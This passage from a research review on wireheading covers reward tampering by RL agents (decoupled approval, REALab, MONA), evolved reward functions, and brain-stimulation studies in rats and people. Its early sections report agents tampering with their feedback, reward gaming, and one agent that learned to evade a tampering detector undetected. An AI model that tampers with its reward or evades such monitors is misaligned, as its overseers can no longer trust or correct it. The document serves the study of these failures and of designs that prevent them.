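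If richer feedback isn't available, the agent can do less damage by optimising less. A *quantiliser* picks at random among all states whose observed reward exceeds some threshold, rather than seeking the best one. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues tested this on a grid of 25 tiles. The good tiles had a true reward of 0.9, and one corrupt tile had an observed reward of 1 but a true reward of 0. A Q-learning agent collected an observed reward of 0.92 per step but a true reward of 0.01. Quantilisers averaged a true reward of 0.67 to 0.77, depending on the threshold, though individual runs varied a lot because some still picked the corrupt tile. The method only works if good states are much more common than corrupt ones.

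### Asking about one action and taking another

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, apply decoupling to actions instead of places. A supervisor judges how good an action would be overall, including its later consequences. The agent can therefore set γ to 0 and simply take the action with the highest expected approval. To prevent an action from corrupting its own assessment, the agent draws two actions independently from the same policy. It carries out one of them, a, and asks the supervisor about the other, k. The training algorithm then adjusts only the probability of the action it asked about:

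Δθ = α · d · ∇ log π(k | s)

Here d is the feedback the agent receives, which may be corrupt.

Suppose a robot can clean, which the supervisor rates at 1, or press a button, which the supervisor rates at 0 but which adds 10 to the next feedback. If the robot asks for feedback on the action it takes, cleaning gets 1 and pressing gets 10, so training favours the button. If it instead chooses the action it asks about separately from the action it takes, the button adds the same average amount to the feedback on both actions, and cleaning stays one point ahead however often the robot presses. When it presses half the time, cleaning averages 6 and pressing averages 5. When it presses nine times out of ten, the averages are 10 and 9.

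In the general proof, the corruption is independent of ∇ log π(k | s), so its contribution to the expected update is the product of their averages. The average of ∇ log π(k | s) is always 0, because a policy can make one action more probable only by making others less probable. The corruption therefore has no effect on the expected update. The argument concerns what the training algorithm reinforces, so it applies whether or not the agent has come to pursue reward as a goal.

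It does require the corruption to raise the feedback on every action equally. Uesato and colleagues admit that this is often unrealistic and call actions that break the requirement "self-aggrandizing actions". For example, an assistant that talks its user into enjoying flattery raises the user's approval of flattery but not of other actions. If the button replaced all feedback with a constant, no algorithm could learn anything while the robot kept pressing the button.

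Even if the agent independently draws the action it asks about and the action it takes, the two can be correlated because both depend on its policy. In the Q-learning version, whenever the policy favours the button, the agent becomes more likely both to ask about it and to press it, so over training, questions about the button coincide with inflated feedback. Uesato and colleagues correct for this by making smaller updates for actions the agent asks about often. In a two-action test, 98 of 100 runs with the correction favoured the right action most of the time, compared with 15 of 100 without it.

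They tested the method on the platform from *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), a simulated 3D world where tampering is physically possible. The world has no separate channel for reward. Feedback is stored as the distance between two blocks, which the agent can push, carry or throw. Moving one block falsifies the next reading, and moving the other falsifies all later readings. In the main task, the agent collects small apples worth 1 each, then unlocks a door to reach a large one worth 10, which ends the episode.

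The researchers counted an episode as tampering if the feedback the agent read ever differed from the true feedback by more than 10:

| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Mean true return |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reward learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
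| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Standard, with a secure reward channel | 6% | 14.8 |

The last row shows how often an agent disturbs the blocks when it has nothing to gain from doing so, and the best decoupled agent matches that rate. The standard agent went straight to the blocks and ignored the apples. The detector had caught every case of tampering by an earlier agent, but an agent trained against it learned to turn between the two blocks, nudging each a little at a time, and tampered undetected in 46 per cent of episodes.

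Approval without decoupling removes most of the tampering. An agent with γ = 0 will not give up reward now to prepare to tamper, however much reward the tampering would bring later. On the first task, the agent gathered apples normally until its path took it past a block, which it then picked up and threw. The need for decoupling therefore depends on how close the intended task brings the agent to chances to tamper with its feedback. On a second task, where the supervisor also disapproved of tampering, every approval agent tampered in at most 3 per cent of episodes, with or without decoupling.

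The supervisor in these experiments was a neural network trained on the true rewards, so it answered accurately about 100 million times. A person in its place would have to judge the long-term effects of actions the agent never takes, and would soon get tired.

*MONA* (2025) uses the approval half of this idea. The agent optimises only the immediate reward for an action plus an overseer's estimate of how much that action improves its future prospects. A strategy that yields reward only after several steps then has to look worthwhile to the overseer at each step, so the agent has no reason to learn one the overseer can't follow. The agent may still hack its reward in a single step, which *MONA* accepts as an easier problem to deal with. It may also fail to learn good plans that the overseer doesn't understand.

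### An untouched function can still be wrong

Everitt and colleagues show that many of these designs can be combined. For instance, a TI-ignoring agent with belief-based rewards has no incentive to tamper with either its reward function or the function's inputs, if the assumptions hold and the reward program can read the agent's beliefs. But they say this leaves open the problem of specifying a good reward function.

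The learning designs only move that problem. A direct learner goes wrong if its designer has misjudged how people express what they want, and a counterfactual learner may accurately recover a mistaken instruction. Decoupled approval depends on the supervisor's approval being accurate. If the supervisor prefers a robot that looks busy, the method will protect that preference from corruption, and the robot will learn to look busy.

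A cleaning robot that combined current-reward optimisation with belief-based rewards would not alter its memory or cover its camera, but under its original program it would still spill dirt in order to sweep it up.

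## Selection on reproduction instead of reward

A robot with a well-protected but flawed reward function will keep spilling dirt until a person corrects the function. Animals also learn from rewards, but they inherit their reward functions from parents that lived long enough to breed, and no person writes or corrects those functions. An individual can still seize its own reward, but if the individuals that do so leave fewer offspring, the tendency becomes rare.

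### Two levels

Abrantes, Abrantes and Oliehoek (2020), in *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning*, describe two processes that shape an animal's brain. Evolution works over generations and, among other things, sets the reward function an animal is born with. Learning works within a single life and changes the animal's policy so that it gets more of that reward. Evolution selects reward functions by how many offspring their carriers leave, not by how much reward those animals collect.

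Suppose cleaning robots could build copies of themselves, and each copy inherited its parent's reward program with an occasional random change. One robot learns to write 100 into its score. This greatly raises its return but doesn't by itself affect how many copies it builds. If the robot then stops recharging or collecting parts, it builds fewer copies, and the next generation contains fewer robots with its reward program.

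Selection on reproduction does not make it harder for an individual to wirehead. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, point out that an animal's reward signals always come from inside it, for example from its dopamine system. Anything that can alter the brain can therefore alter the signal. All the earlier calculations of when tampering is worthwhile still apply to an individual that seeks reward.

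Selection on reproduction doesn't depend on a reward signal that an animal could fake. A lineage can increase its share of the next generation only by leaving more offspring. A warbler that mistakes a cuckoo's chick for its own may find feeding it just as rewarding, but it has no more descendants as a result.

### How fast wireheads disappear

Suppose that 1 per cent of a population are wireheads, that their offspring inherit the tendency, and that they leave on average 0.9 times as many offspring as the others. For simplicity, each animal has one parent. If the share of wireheads is now p, their share in the next generation is

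p′ = 0.9p / (0.9p + 1 − p).

The odds are easier to follow than the share, because each generation multiplies them by 0.9. They start at 1 to 99, and after 50 generations they have been multiplied by 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.005. Wireheads then make up about 0.005 per cent of the population. If the population stays at a million, their number falls from 10,000 to about 52.

They never quite disappear, because errors in copying produce new ones. Suppose that one in 100,000 offspring of ordinary parents is born a wirehead. Selection removes about 0.1p of the population's wirehead share in each generation and mutation adds 0.00001, so the two balance when p is 0.00001/0.1, or 1 in 10,000. In general, the lasting share is roughly the mutation rate divided by the cost in fitness:

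| Cost in fitness | Share after 50 generations, from 1% and without mutation | Lasting share with mutation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.95% | 1 in 100 |
| 0.01 | 0.61% | 1 in 1,000 |
| 0.1 | 0.005% | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 (no offspring) | 0 | 1 in 100,000 |

Selection keeps wireheading rare in a population but does not protect the individuals that develop it. If wireheads have 10% fewer offspring, a population of a million will always contain about a hundred of them. Selection also acts against wireheading only when it reduces the number of offspring, so it does not act against an animal that spends an hour a day stimulating itself but raises as many young as its neighbours.

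Selection fails to make wireheading rare in at least four situations:

- *There is no heritable variation.* If every animal is equally susceptible, or if the differences come only from luck, the offspring of those that resist are as susceptible as anyone else's.
- *Wireheading has no cost to reproduction.* Its share then drifts at random. A very small cost makes little difference in a small population, since chance largely swamps a cost of 0.001 among a hundred animals.
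- *The exploit is too new.* Selection needs generations to act, and the exploit may spread within one.
- *The harm comes only after breeding.* An exploit that ruins an animal once it has raised its last young doesn't change how many it leaves, unless older animals help to raise their relatives.

New exploits can be dangerous even when some animals resist them. Suppose one in 100,000 animals resists an exploit, and the rest leave 10% fewer offspring because of it. The resistant animals then need about 109 generations to make up half the population, or about 2,700 years for a species with a generation of 25 years. The population may not last that long. If resistant animals leave one offspring each and susceptible ones leave an average of 0.9, a population of a million starts with ten resistant animals. By the time resistant animals make up half the population, only about 20 animals are left.

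### The best reward function to inherit

One might expect selection to push the inherited reward function towards fitness itself, so that an animal would get a reward for each offspring and nothing else. Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, show why it need not. They define the optimal reward function as

r\* = arg max over r of E[F(h)].

Here h is the life history of a given learner that uses r as its reward function, and F(h) is the fitness of that life, such as the number of offspring. The average is over the environments the learner may be born into and the chance events of its life. The learner tries to maximize r, but one r is better than another if it leads to a higher average F.

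By this definition, r\* never does worse than a reward equal to fitness, if that reward is among the candidates. It can do better because a learner has only one life, and births come too late and too seldom for it to learn much from them. Singh and colleagues cite an argument by Larry Samuelson and Jeroen Swinkels about human preferences. An agent that fully understood the world would do best to want only descendants. Without that understanding, it does better if it also wants things that usually lead to descendants, such as food and sex.

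Singh, Lewis and Barto tested the idea on a simulated animal in a grid of 36 squares, divided into four rooms. Food is in one corner and water in another for the animal's whole life of 75,000 steps. The corners differ from life to life, so the animal has to learn where to go, using Q-learning. Eating satisfies its hunger for one step and adds 1 to its fitness. Drinking doesn't add to fitness, but the animal can't eat while thirsty, and its thirst returns an average of ten steps after a drink.

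The researchers tried 3,240 reward functions that depended only on whether the animal was hungry and whether it was thirsty. Many of them led to more meals than the best function based on fitness alone, and every one of these penalised thirst. The best gave these rewards:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Has just eaten | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The difference of 0.04 between the two rewards for a hungry animal is enough to send it to the water. With γ = 0.99, staying hungry and thirsty forever gives a return of −5, while standing at the water and drinking gives about −1. Eating is still better than standing there, because each meal brings at least 0.5. If the reward for being hungry but not thirsty were +0.5, an animal could earn a return of about 50 at the water without ever eating. Some of the reward functions the researchers tried had this kind of flaw. They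 kept the animal free of thirst for longer than the best function did, but rewarded this so much that it ate too seldom. Selection on meals would remove this reward gaming.

The best inherited reward function can also reward behavior that has no use at the time. In another experiment, the animal lived for 10,000 steps without any food, then for another 10,000 with food in closed boxes. The food escaped unless the animal ate it as soon as it opened the box. The best reward function made hunger slightly less unpleasant when a box was half open. Animals with this function learned to find and open boxes in the first half of their lives and could eat as soon as the food appeared, while animals with a reward based on fitness only began to learn then.

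### Why the gap depends on the learner

A good inherited reward for a poor learner can differ greatly from fitness. Singh and colleagues put a simulated bird in a small grid with three dead-end corridors and a worm at the end of one. When the bird eats the worm, another appears at the end of a different corridor. The bird can't see a worm until reaching it, and it plans with a model that ignores where it has already looked, so it keeps expecting food where it has found food before.

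| Reward function | Worms eaten in 10,000 steps |
|---|---|
| 1 for eating, 0 otherwise | 1.1 |
| 0 always, so the bird moves at random | 60.5 |
| Best found: some reward for eating, more for actions not tried recently | 408.7 |

A bird rewarded only for eating gets stuck, usually after its first worm. The best reward function keeps the bird searching by giving nearly seven times as much weight to trying neglected actions as to eating. This reward function compensates for the bird's faulty model without improving it.

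In *The Optimal Reward Problem*, Sorg (2011) varied the learner's ability directly by letting the bird see the worm but limiting how many steps ahead it could plan. A bird that planned eight steps ahead could reach a worm from anywhere, so rewarding only eating worked as well as any other reward. A bird that couldn't plan at all moved at random whatever its reward. At most depths in between, adding a reward for neglected actions helped, sometimes at least as much as planning two steps further ahead. The gap between the best reward and fitness therefore depends on the learner as well as the task, and it closes if the learner is good enough.

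When an agent's life is short, the best reward function can reverse the order of the original values. In another of Sorg's experiments, eating a worm is worth 0.04 points and eating a fish is worth 1. Fishing requires the agent to carry a worm across the grid without eating it, and takes about 12,000 steps to learn. For lives of 12,000 to 25,000 steps, the best reward function made worms very rewarding and fish very unpleasant, because the agent could learn to fish but wouldn't have time to benefit from it. For lives of 26,000 steps or more, it rewarded fish and penalised worms. An agent whose rewards kept the original order started fishing only when its life was 40,000 steps long.

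This makes it hard to find errors in an inherited reward function by comparing the function with fitness. Sorg mentions another example from Samuelson and Swinkels, in which many people stay afraid of a snake after hearing that it is harmless. People sometimes misidentify snakes, and someone who wrongly believes a snake is harmless may die from testing that belief, so a fear that is excessive for most snakes may still be the best one to inherit.

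Wherever the inherited reward differs from fitness in this way, though, some change of behaviour is likely to raise one and lower the other, which makes them a hackable pair. Selection removes the difference only if enough learners exploit it. Suppose animals with one reward function leave 10 offspring each, except those that discover an exploit, which leave none. Animals with a second function, which has no exploit but makes learning less effective, leave 9. If a fifth of the animals with the first function discover the exploit, that function averages 8 offspring per animal, and selection favours the second. If only one in twenty discovers it, the average is 9.5, so selection favours the first function and one animal in twenty wireheads in every generation.

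A more intelligent learner would find the exploit more often. A reward function that worked well for an animal's ancestors can therefore work badly for its more intelligent descendants, until selection changes it. The right reward function also depends on the other animals around. Abrantes and colleagues note that when many agents evolve together, each one's behaviour affects the fitness of the others, so the reward function has no clear fixed point.

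Abrantes and colleagues avoid the slow search by giving simulated agents a fixed reward based on the survival and reproduction of their genes. They found that these agents survived and reproduced better than agents produced by a leading evolutionary algorithm. The reward has to come from outside the agents, which is possible only in a simulation. The agents also again have a signal that they could in principle counterfeit, a weakness that selection on offspring avoids.

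### Constant rewards and inherited behaviour

An animal that inherited a constant reward function would learn nothing useful from it, which is a disadvantage wherever the animal has to learn. In the corridors, birds whose reward was always 0 ate 60.5 worms, about 0.15 times as many as birds with the best function. If offspring are proportional to worms eaten, birds with this constant reward would fall from 1 per cent of the population to less than one in a million in five generations. A reward equal to fitness is even worse. Birds with that reward eat 1.1 worms, so birds with the constant reward, which move at random, would displace them almost at once.

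Adding a constant to every reward can also affect a learner, even where it wouldn't affect an ideal agent. In the food and water experiment, the learner did very poorly with a positive reward for a meal and 0 otherwise. Singh, Lewis and Barto got much better results when they allowed the reward for being hungry to be negative. They suggest that a small penalty makes the learner explore, as it did the robot that tried each action in turn when its reward was stuck at −0.5.

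A constant reward for every step alive could turn an animal that plans ahead into something like Ring and Orseau's survival agent. Selection would favour this only to the extent that a longer life brings more offspring. An animal too cautious to approach a mate may outlive its neighbours but leave no descendants.

A constant reward does no harm if an animal inherits its behaviour directly and does not learn from the reward. Schmidgall and Hays (2021), in *Evolutionary self-replication as a mechanism for producing artificial intelligence*, use no reward. Each of their agents is a small neural network that lives in one cell of a row. At every step, it has some chance of placing a randomly altered copy of itself in a neighbouring cell, but only if that cell is empty. An agent dies when it meets a condition set by its task, such as letting a pole topple over.

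Agents that live longer have more chances to copy themselves. In the pole-balancing task, the first 200 agents survived for about 100 steps on average. Soon after the 300th, one appeared that never dropped the pole. Its copies filled the row, and no agent died after that. This process has no reward signal, so wireheading in the strict sense is impossible.

The agents still found ways to survive that a person might not have wanted. In a version of the video game Pong, an agent died if its opponent scored. The surviving lineage found a paddle position from which the opponent would return the ball to the same place forever, so neither side scored. In Space Invaders, where the game and the agent's life both end when the last alien dies, a lineage learned to shoot every alien except one and then dodge its fire. These agents really did survive, and the fault lay in the rules of life and death that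 people had written.

Schmidgall and Hays found that adding a need for food helped. When an agent had to score at intervals to stay alive, the endless rally no longer kept it alive, and the lineage found a position from which it could score without ever losing a point. A simulated arm that had to touch a target to get energy whirled about until it hit it. When moving also used energy, the arm reached for the target carefully.

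Their method can fail when inheritance is too unreliable. In a walking task with random variation in the agents' movements, the average lifespan would start to rise and then crash, and sometimes the whole population died out. A good walker could die by bad luck, and each of its copies carried changes that might spoil its gait. Walking became stable when only one copy in ten mutated and copies could go to any cell in the row.

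### Letting reward functions evolve

Kanagawa and Doya (2024) simulated both levels together in *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action by Simulating Birth and Death*. Their agents move around a flat world and eat food to keep up their energy. At each step, an agent with more energy is less likely to die and more likely to have a child, and the risk of death also grows with age. The simulation has no separate step for ranking agents or picking parents.

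A child inherits its parent's reward function, with small random changes, but none of what the parent has learned. The function has two weights:

reward = w_food × (food eaten) + 0.01 × w_act × (effort of moving)

Both weights start close to 0, so at first the agents have almost no reason to eat. Each agent learns during its life by PPO, the algorithm Metoyer also used. Kanagawa and Doya ran the simulation five times for about ten million steps, or 300 to 400 generations.

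The weight for food became positive in all five runs, and usually large. The weight for effort became slightly negative in three runs, as one would expect if it stops agents from wasting energy. In the other two it became strongly positive, so exertion itself was rewarding. Kanagawa and Doya guess that this gets newborn agents moving before they have found any food, though it may make experienced ones inefficient.

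Chance could also explain the split. Mutation alone eventually moves both weights far from 0 in either direction, so a weight with little effect on births might end up positive in some runs and negative in others. The food result is harder to explain by chance, since five independent weights would all be positive only once in 32 times.

The weights evolved little when food was easy to get. In a smaller world with the same food supply, agents lived about 19 times as long on average, and neither weight moved far from its starting point. The same happened when all the food appeared near the centre. Kanagawa and Doya attribute this to weak selection, because an agent could do well in these worlds whatever it found rewarding. If a run lasted the same number of steps, longer lives would also have meant fewer generations for selection to act on. When the food supply moved from corner to corner,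 the weights did evolve, and the weight for effort was mostly negative in all five runs.

Selection did not remove every bad reward, even where it worked. When the researchers added poisonous food, which cost an agent energy, most runs evolved a positive reward for eating it. The agents survived because their reward for normal food was larger. Their rewards for a third kind of food, which was safe but not very nourishing, ranged from negative to positive.

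In these simulations, the world stayed much the same while the reward functions evolved. *Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment* (Bailey, 2025) instead varies the number of coins in the world until a harmless reward becomes harmful. Its simulated creatures live for at most 200 seconds, eat plants and each other, and mate. At first, they get a reward of 1 for an offspring and 0.3 for each coin they pick up. Coins are useless, and collecting them takes time and energy. The population thrives with ten new coins every ten seconds. With more than about 50 in the same time, so many creatures chase coins instead of eating and breeding that the population always dies out.

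Bailey then raised the supply of coins gradually, at a slower or a faster rate, to at least 100 every ten seconds by the middle of the experiment. In some conditions, mothers could change the rewards they passed on. These mothers inherited an expectation of how much they would earn from coins by a given age. A mother that had earned more than expected for her age passed on a higher reward for coins, and one that had earned less passed on a lower one. The same rule applied to the rewards for eating and for offspring. In some conditions, other inherited traits, such as body size and lifespan, could also evolve.

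| Rewards | Other inherited traits | Populations that survived the slower rise | Populations that survived the faster rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, no further learning | Fixed | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Fixed, with learning | Fixed | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Fixed, with learning | Evolving | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Changed by mothers, with learning | Fixed | 8 of 10 | 10 of 12 |
| Changed by mothers, with learning | Evolving | 9 of 12 | 0 of 12 |

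With fixed rewards, the creatures had no inherited differences in what they found rewarding, so selection could not make coins less attractive. With learning, the population took roughly 50% longer to collapse, but it still collapsed because the creatures were learning to satisfy the same reward function. Where mothers could change the rewards and the population survived, the reward for a coin fell from 0.3 to about 0.03. The creatures still picked up coins that lay nearby but no longer gave up food or a mate for them.

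The results for evolving traits suggest that more evolution is not always safer. When traits could evolve and coins increased quickly, all 12 populations died out, even though mothers could change the rewards. With fixed rewards, populations whose traits could evolve collapsed sooner on average than those whose traits could not.

Bailey also turned the coins into vitamins, which gave energy and made reproduction more likely. The reward for picking them up rose to its maximum of 1, and all 12 populations survived. When the coins were a weak poison and increased slowly, 9 of 12 populations survived, and their reward for coins was about 0.01. A stronger poison that increased faster killed all 12, on average within 5,000 seconds, or 25 maximum lifespans.

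Bailey's experiment doesn't test selection alone, because a mother's experience changes the reward function her young inherit, which doesn't happen in natural selection. The creatures also learn a single shared policy, so inheriting a low reward for coins doesn't make a creature behave differently from its neighbours. Selection still acts because creatures that happen to collect many coins leave fewer offspring, and so pass on their raised reward for coins less often. Kanagawa and Doya's simulation is closer to natural selection because each agent learns from its own inherited rewards.

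### Too much reward and too little

Selection corrects some errors in an inherited reward function faster than others. In *Hedonic asymmetries* (2020), Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, uses this to explain why it seems so much easier to make a person's life terrible than to make it wonderful. An animal that gets too much reward for something useless seeks it out and may do little else, so it has far fewer offspring. An animal that gets too little reward for something harmless just avoids it, which hardly affects how many offspring it has. Selection therefore removes easy sources of pleasure and leaves easy sources of pain.

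Suppose that an animal has ten equally good kinds of food. A mutation that makes an eleventh, worthless kind taste best might halve the animal's number of offspring, because it would eat little else. A mutation that makes one of the ten taste foul might reduce the number by only 1 per cent, because the animal can eat the other nine. If each mutation occurs in one birth in 100,000, the first will persist in about one animal in 50,000 and the second in about one in 1,000.

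The argument applies only to things that an animal can do without. If all food tasted foul, the animal would starve, so too little reward would be as deadly as too much. Thirst was an intermediate case in the experiment with food and water. Animals ate less than they could have when the penalty for thirst was either absent or too large, because they needed water but could also spend too long on it.

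Kanagawa and Doya's results support half of the argument. Their agents could do without the less nourishing food, and a negative reward for it survived in some runs, as Christiano would predict. But so did the positive reward for poison, which is the kind of error that selection should remove. Selection can act against an excessive reward only if the reward changes what animals do. The poison was less plentiful than normal food and less rewarding to most agents, so they probably didn't eat enough of it to have many fewer offspring.

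## Animals and people that trigger their own rewards

A simulated creature encounters only the shortcuts to reward its programmer puts in its world. Real animals have learned from inherited rewards for hundreds of millions of years, and in the past century people have given some animals, and themselves, shortcuts that none of their ancestors encountered. If selection on offspring protects a reward function only against exploits that have existed for long enough, animals should resist old shortcuts that reduce reproduction but use many new ones.

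### Current or food

In *Effects of the availability of rewarding septal and hypothalamic stimulation*, Routtenberg and Lindy (1965) tested whether rats would go hungry to get electrical brain stimulation, which the first lever experiments couldn't show. Hungry rats had to choose between food and pressing a lever for stimulation during their only chance to eat that day. Some kept pressing for stimulation and lost weight. Retellings often exaggerate this result, claiming that any rat with such a lever will starve itself to death.

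In *The self-deprivation phenomenon*, Rossi and Stutz (1978) found that only half the rats they tested deprived themselves. Each rat went without water for 23½ hours a day and then spent 30 minutes in a box with a water lever on one wall and a current lever on the opposite wall. Each press delivered 0.1 ml of water or 0.3 seconds of current. The rats had this choice for four days, and the researchers later repeated the test with food pellets. They counted a rat as depriving itself if, on all four days, it pressed for water or food less than half as often as before, with no sign of recovery.

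Eight of the 16 rats almost completely neglected water, and the same eight neglected food. The other eight kept eating and drinking at a steady rate. Seven of the rats that deprived themselves had the electrode in the medial forebrain bundle, a tract of nerve fibres that is central to reward, and the eighth had it in an area where those fibres converge. None of the other rats had an electrode in the bundle. The researchers had excluded six rats that hardly pressed for current even when nothing else was available, so only eight of the 22 rats with electrodes gave up food for current.

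These eight stopped eating because they preferred the current, not because it took away their hunger. An earlier researcher had suggested that the current reduced hunger by imitating the brain's signal that food had arrived, and Routtenberg's group had suggested that it did so by changing body temperature and blood sugar. Rossi and Stutz tested whether the current reduced hunger by recording when each rat pressed for it and later replaying the same bursts while only the food or water lever worked. The rats did not eat or drink significantly less.

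*Feasibility and Safety of Continuous and Chronic Bilateral Deep Brain Stimulation* (2015) describes rats that received current in the same bundle continuously for up to six weeks. The rats lost weight at first, but their weight stabilised within one to three weeks and then rose. The paper presents this as refuting the idea that the current's reward outweighs the need to eat. But these rats did not control the current, so they never had to give up a meal for it. The result agrees with the replay test and doesn't conflict with the choices that Rossi and Stutz observed.

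### What changes the choice

In Rossi and Stutz's box, each press delivered a burst of current, and the rat had half an hour to get a whole day's food. Other experiments varied the work required and the alternatives available. Shizgal's *On the neural computation of utility* reviews many of them, including a series with Kent Conover in which rats chose between current and sugar water. When the current was weak, the rats took the sugar water, even if they had worked hard for the same current when there was no sugar water. Above a certain strength, they took only the current. They behaved as though they were comparing the two on a single scale.

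Rats also respond differently to food and current when each takes more lever presses to get. Steven Hursh and Benjamin Natelson showed in 1981 that a rat with no other source of food presses more and eats almost as much as before, but takes much less current. Green and Rachlin (1991), in *Economic Substitutability of Electrical Brain Stimulation, Food, and Water*, varied the number of presses that each of two levers required. Rats readily switched between current and either food or water as the relative number of presses changed, but were much less willing to trade food for water. A rat that skips meals for current at one press a burst might therefore go back to eating if each burst took more presses.

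In two experiments that Shizgal describes, thirsty rats chose electrical brain stimulation over water if they had just received some stimulation without working for it, but otherwise chose water.

Shizgal and Conover also worked out where in the reward system the electrode acts. When they depleted rats of sodium, salt water became much more rewarding, but the current did not. When they let sugar water build up in a rat's gut, more sugar water became far less rewarding and sometimes unpleasant, while the current lost little or none of its appeal. They concluded that the body adjusts the value of a taste to its needs before that value reaches the common scale, and that the electrode acts after the adjustment.

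That adjustment helps keep reward in line with fitness, because food improves a full animal's chances of breeding less than a hungry one's. Tomasik argues that a learner without boredom or diminishing returns may exploit one source of reward until it dies of exhaustion or thirst. Rats with electrodes in the hypothalamus are in a similar position, and Olds found that they pressed the lever until they were exhausted.

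### People with a switch

In *Electrical Self-Stimulation of the Brain in Man* (1963), the psychiatrist Robert Heath described two patients who could stimulate their own brains. He reported that patients would press the button at a high rate for reasons other than pleasure, so the number of presses can't establish how much a person or a rat enjoys the stimulation.

Heath's group at Tulane University also gave a 35-year-old man a lever and a button connected to electrodes in eight parts of his brain, then varied which electrodes each device controlled. *When "altering brain function" becomes "mind control"* (Koivuniemi and Otto, 2014) points out that there is no statement in the published account that he consented or understood the purpose.

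The best-known of Heath's patients is B-19, a 24-year-old gay man who was in police custody when he agreed to an experiment meant to change his sexual orientation. According to Scientific American's *Bizarre Brain-Implant Experiment Sought to “Cure” Homosexuality*, he stimulated his septal region 1,200 times in one three-hour session, or about once every nine seconds. In other sessions he did so 1,500 and 900 times, and he protested whenever the researchers took the device away. The neuropsychologist Elliot Valenstein criticised Heath for working without proper controls and reading the results he wanted into the data. The counts are probably more reliable than Heath's interpretation of them, but they cover only a few supervised sessions and don't show what B-19 would have given up for the stimulation outside the laboratory.

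*Compulsive thalamic self-stimulation* (Portenoy, Jarden and colleagues, 1986) describes a 48-year-old woman with an electrode in her thalamus, which doctors had implanted to treat chronic pain. She discovered that stimulation also produced erotic sensations. At the worst point, she used the stimulator all day and neglected her hygiene and her family. She developed a chronic sore on the finger that turned the dial, and often tampered with the device to get a stronger current. She sometimes begged for someone to restrict her access to it, then soon demanded it back. Mind Hacks' *Erotic self-stimulation and brain implants* (2008) quotes the report at length.

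This is wireheading in the strict sense, and it led her to tamper further with the source of the reward. But doctors write case reports about patients who surprise them, not about those who use their stimulators as intended. Mind Hacks also mentions a man with an electrode for Parkinson's disease who merely grew fond of the "morphine like" feeling he got from switching it on and off.

The rats' behaviour and the woman's case support one half of the account, that an individual with a direct route to its reward may take it even when doing so greatly harms it. They don't test the other half, that selection removes wireheads. Researchers decide which laboratory rats breed, and offspring don't inherit the electrodes. The woman was 48, so even complete absorption in the device would probably not have changed how many children she had, although it could have affected how well she looked after them.

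### Drugs, sweeteners and contraception

Other shortcuts have reached far more people. The table gives their ages in generations of 25 years. Its estimates of how much each shortcut reduces the number of offspring are rough judgements, not measurements.

| Shortcut | Signal it triggers | What the signal used to track | Age in generations | Likely cost in offspring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electrodes | Reward circuits, directly | Useful things such as food and water | About 3 | Hardly any, since so few people have them |
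| Fermented drinks | Reward circuits, through the blood | The same | At least 360 | Small for most drinkers, larger for heavy ones |
| Purified cocaine and heroin | Reward circuits, through the blood | The same | 6 or 7 | Possibly large for heavy users |
| Artificial sweeteners | Sweet taste | Sugar, and so energy | About 6 | Close to none |
| Contraceptive pill | None | Not applicable | Fewer than 3 | Up to all the children a person would have had |

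Drugs are the closest parallel to electrical stimulation of the brain. According to Shizgal, cocaine, amphetamine, heroin, cannabis and nicotine all make brain stimulation more rewarding, which suggests that they act on some of the same circuitry. They increase reward without the useful event that normally comes before it. Rats with unlimited access to intravenous stimulants may keep taking them until they die.

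Tomasik expects addicts to leave fewer descendants, because they are more interested in the next dose than in food, sex or power. This is plausible, but Tomasik gives no figures. An addiction that begins after someone has had children also reduces their number of descendants less than one that begins at 16.

An artificial sweetener gives unaltered reward circuits a false input. The tongue signals sugar that isn't there, much as the robot's camera showed a clean floor when a cloth covered it. Junk food is closer to reward gaming because it exploits what the reward function rewards. Its sugar and fat are real, but more concentrated than our ancestors would often have found. Tomasik counts junk food among the ways a society drifts towards wireheading. It can shorten lives, but much of the harm comes late, when most people have already had their children.

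Tomasik puts sex with birth control on the same list, but it isn't wireheading as this report uses the word. The pleasure still comes from sex. The pill prevents pregnancy, but it doesn't produce the pleasure or falsify anything the body senses. Many people also use it for reasons other than getting more reward, such as finishing a degree or looking after the children they already have.

Contraception may nevertheless reduce fitness more than anything else in the table. A person who uses it reliably for life has no children, however well their reward system works. Using it only to space births may reduce fitness only slightly. Selection could favour people who want children for their own sake, if that desire is partly heritable. Suppose 1 per cent of people inherit this desire and have 10 per cent more children than everyone else. By the same simple arithmetic as before, they would make up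 half the population after about 48 generations, or 1,200 years.

### Signs of an answer to old exploits

Tomasik predicts that if animals encounter a drug often enough, selection will eventually favour those that don't find it very rewarding. Alcohol is a good candidate for this effect in humans, who have made fermented drinks for at least 9,000 years.

The body breaks alcohol down into a poison, acetaldehyde, which an enzyme then clears. Many people in East Asia inherit a variant of the enzyme that works poorly, so drinking makes them flush and feel sick. The variant may not reduce the pleasure of alcohol, but it adds a punishment. In *Behavioral proxies compete by the time courses of their rewards*, Ainslie (2024) suggests that evolution is probably correcting the reward system's vulnerability to drugs, and cites a gene that makes alcohol less attractive in some populations.

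There has been enough time for a variant to become common. In the one-parent model, a variant that starts in one person in 10,000 reaches a quarter of the population in 360 generations if its carriers leave about 2.3 per cent more offspring than others. If heavy drinking was widespread for only the last 100 generations, its carriers would need to leave about 8.5 per cent more.

But the variant is a plausible, unproven example of selection closing an exploit, because its effect on drinking doesn't show why it spread. It could have become common by chance in a small founding population, or because it helped its carriers in another way, such as by protecting them from disease. Europeans have also drunk beer and wine for thousands of years, yet almost none of them carry it, though that may only be because the mutation didn't arise there. Stronger evidence would show that the variant began to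 spread when alcohol became common, and that its carriers left more children because they drank less.

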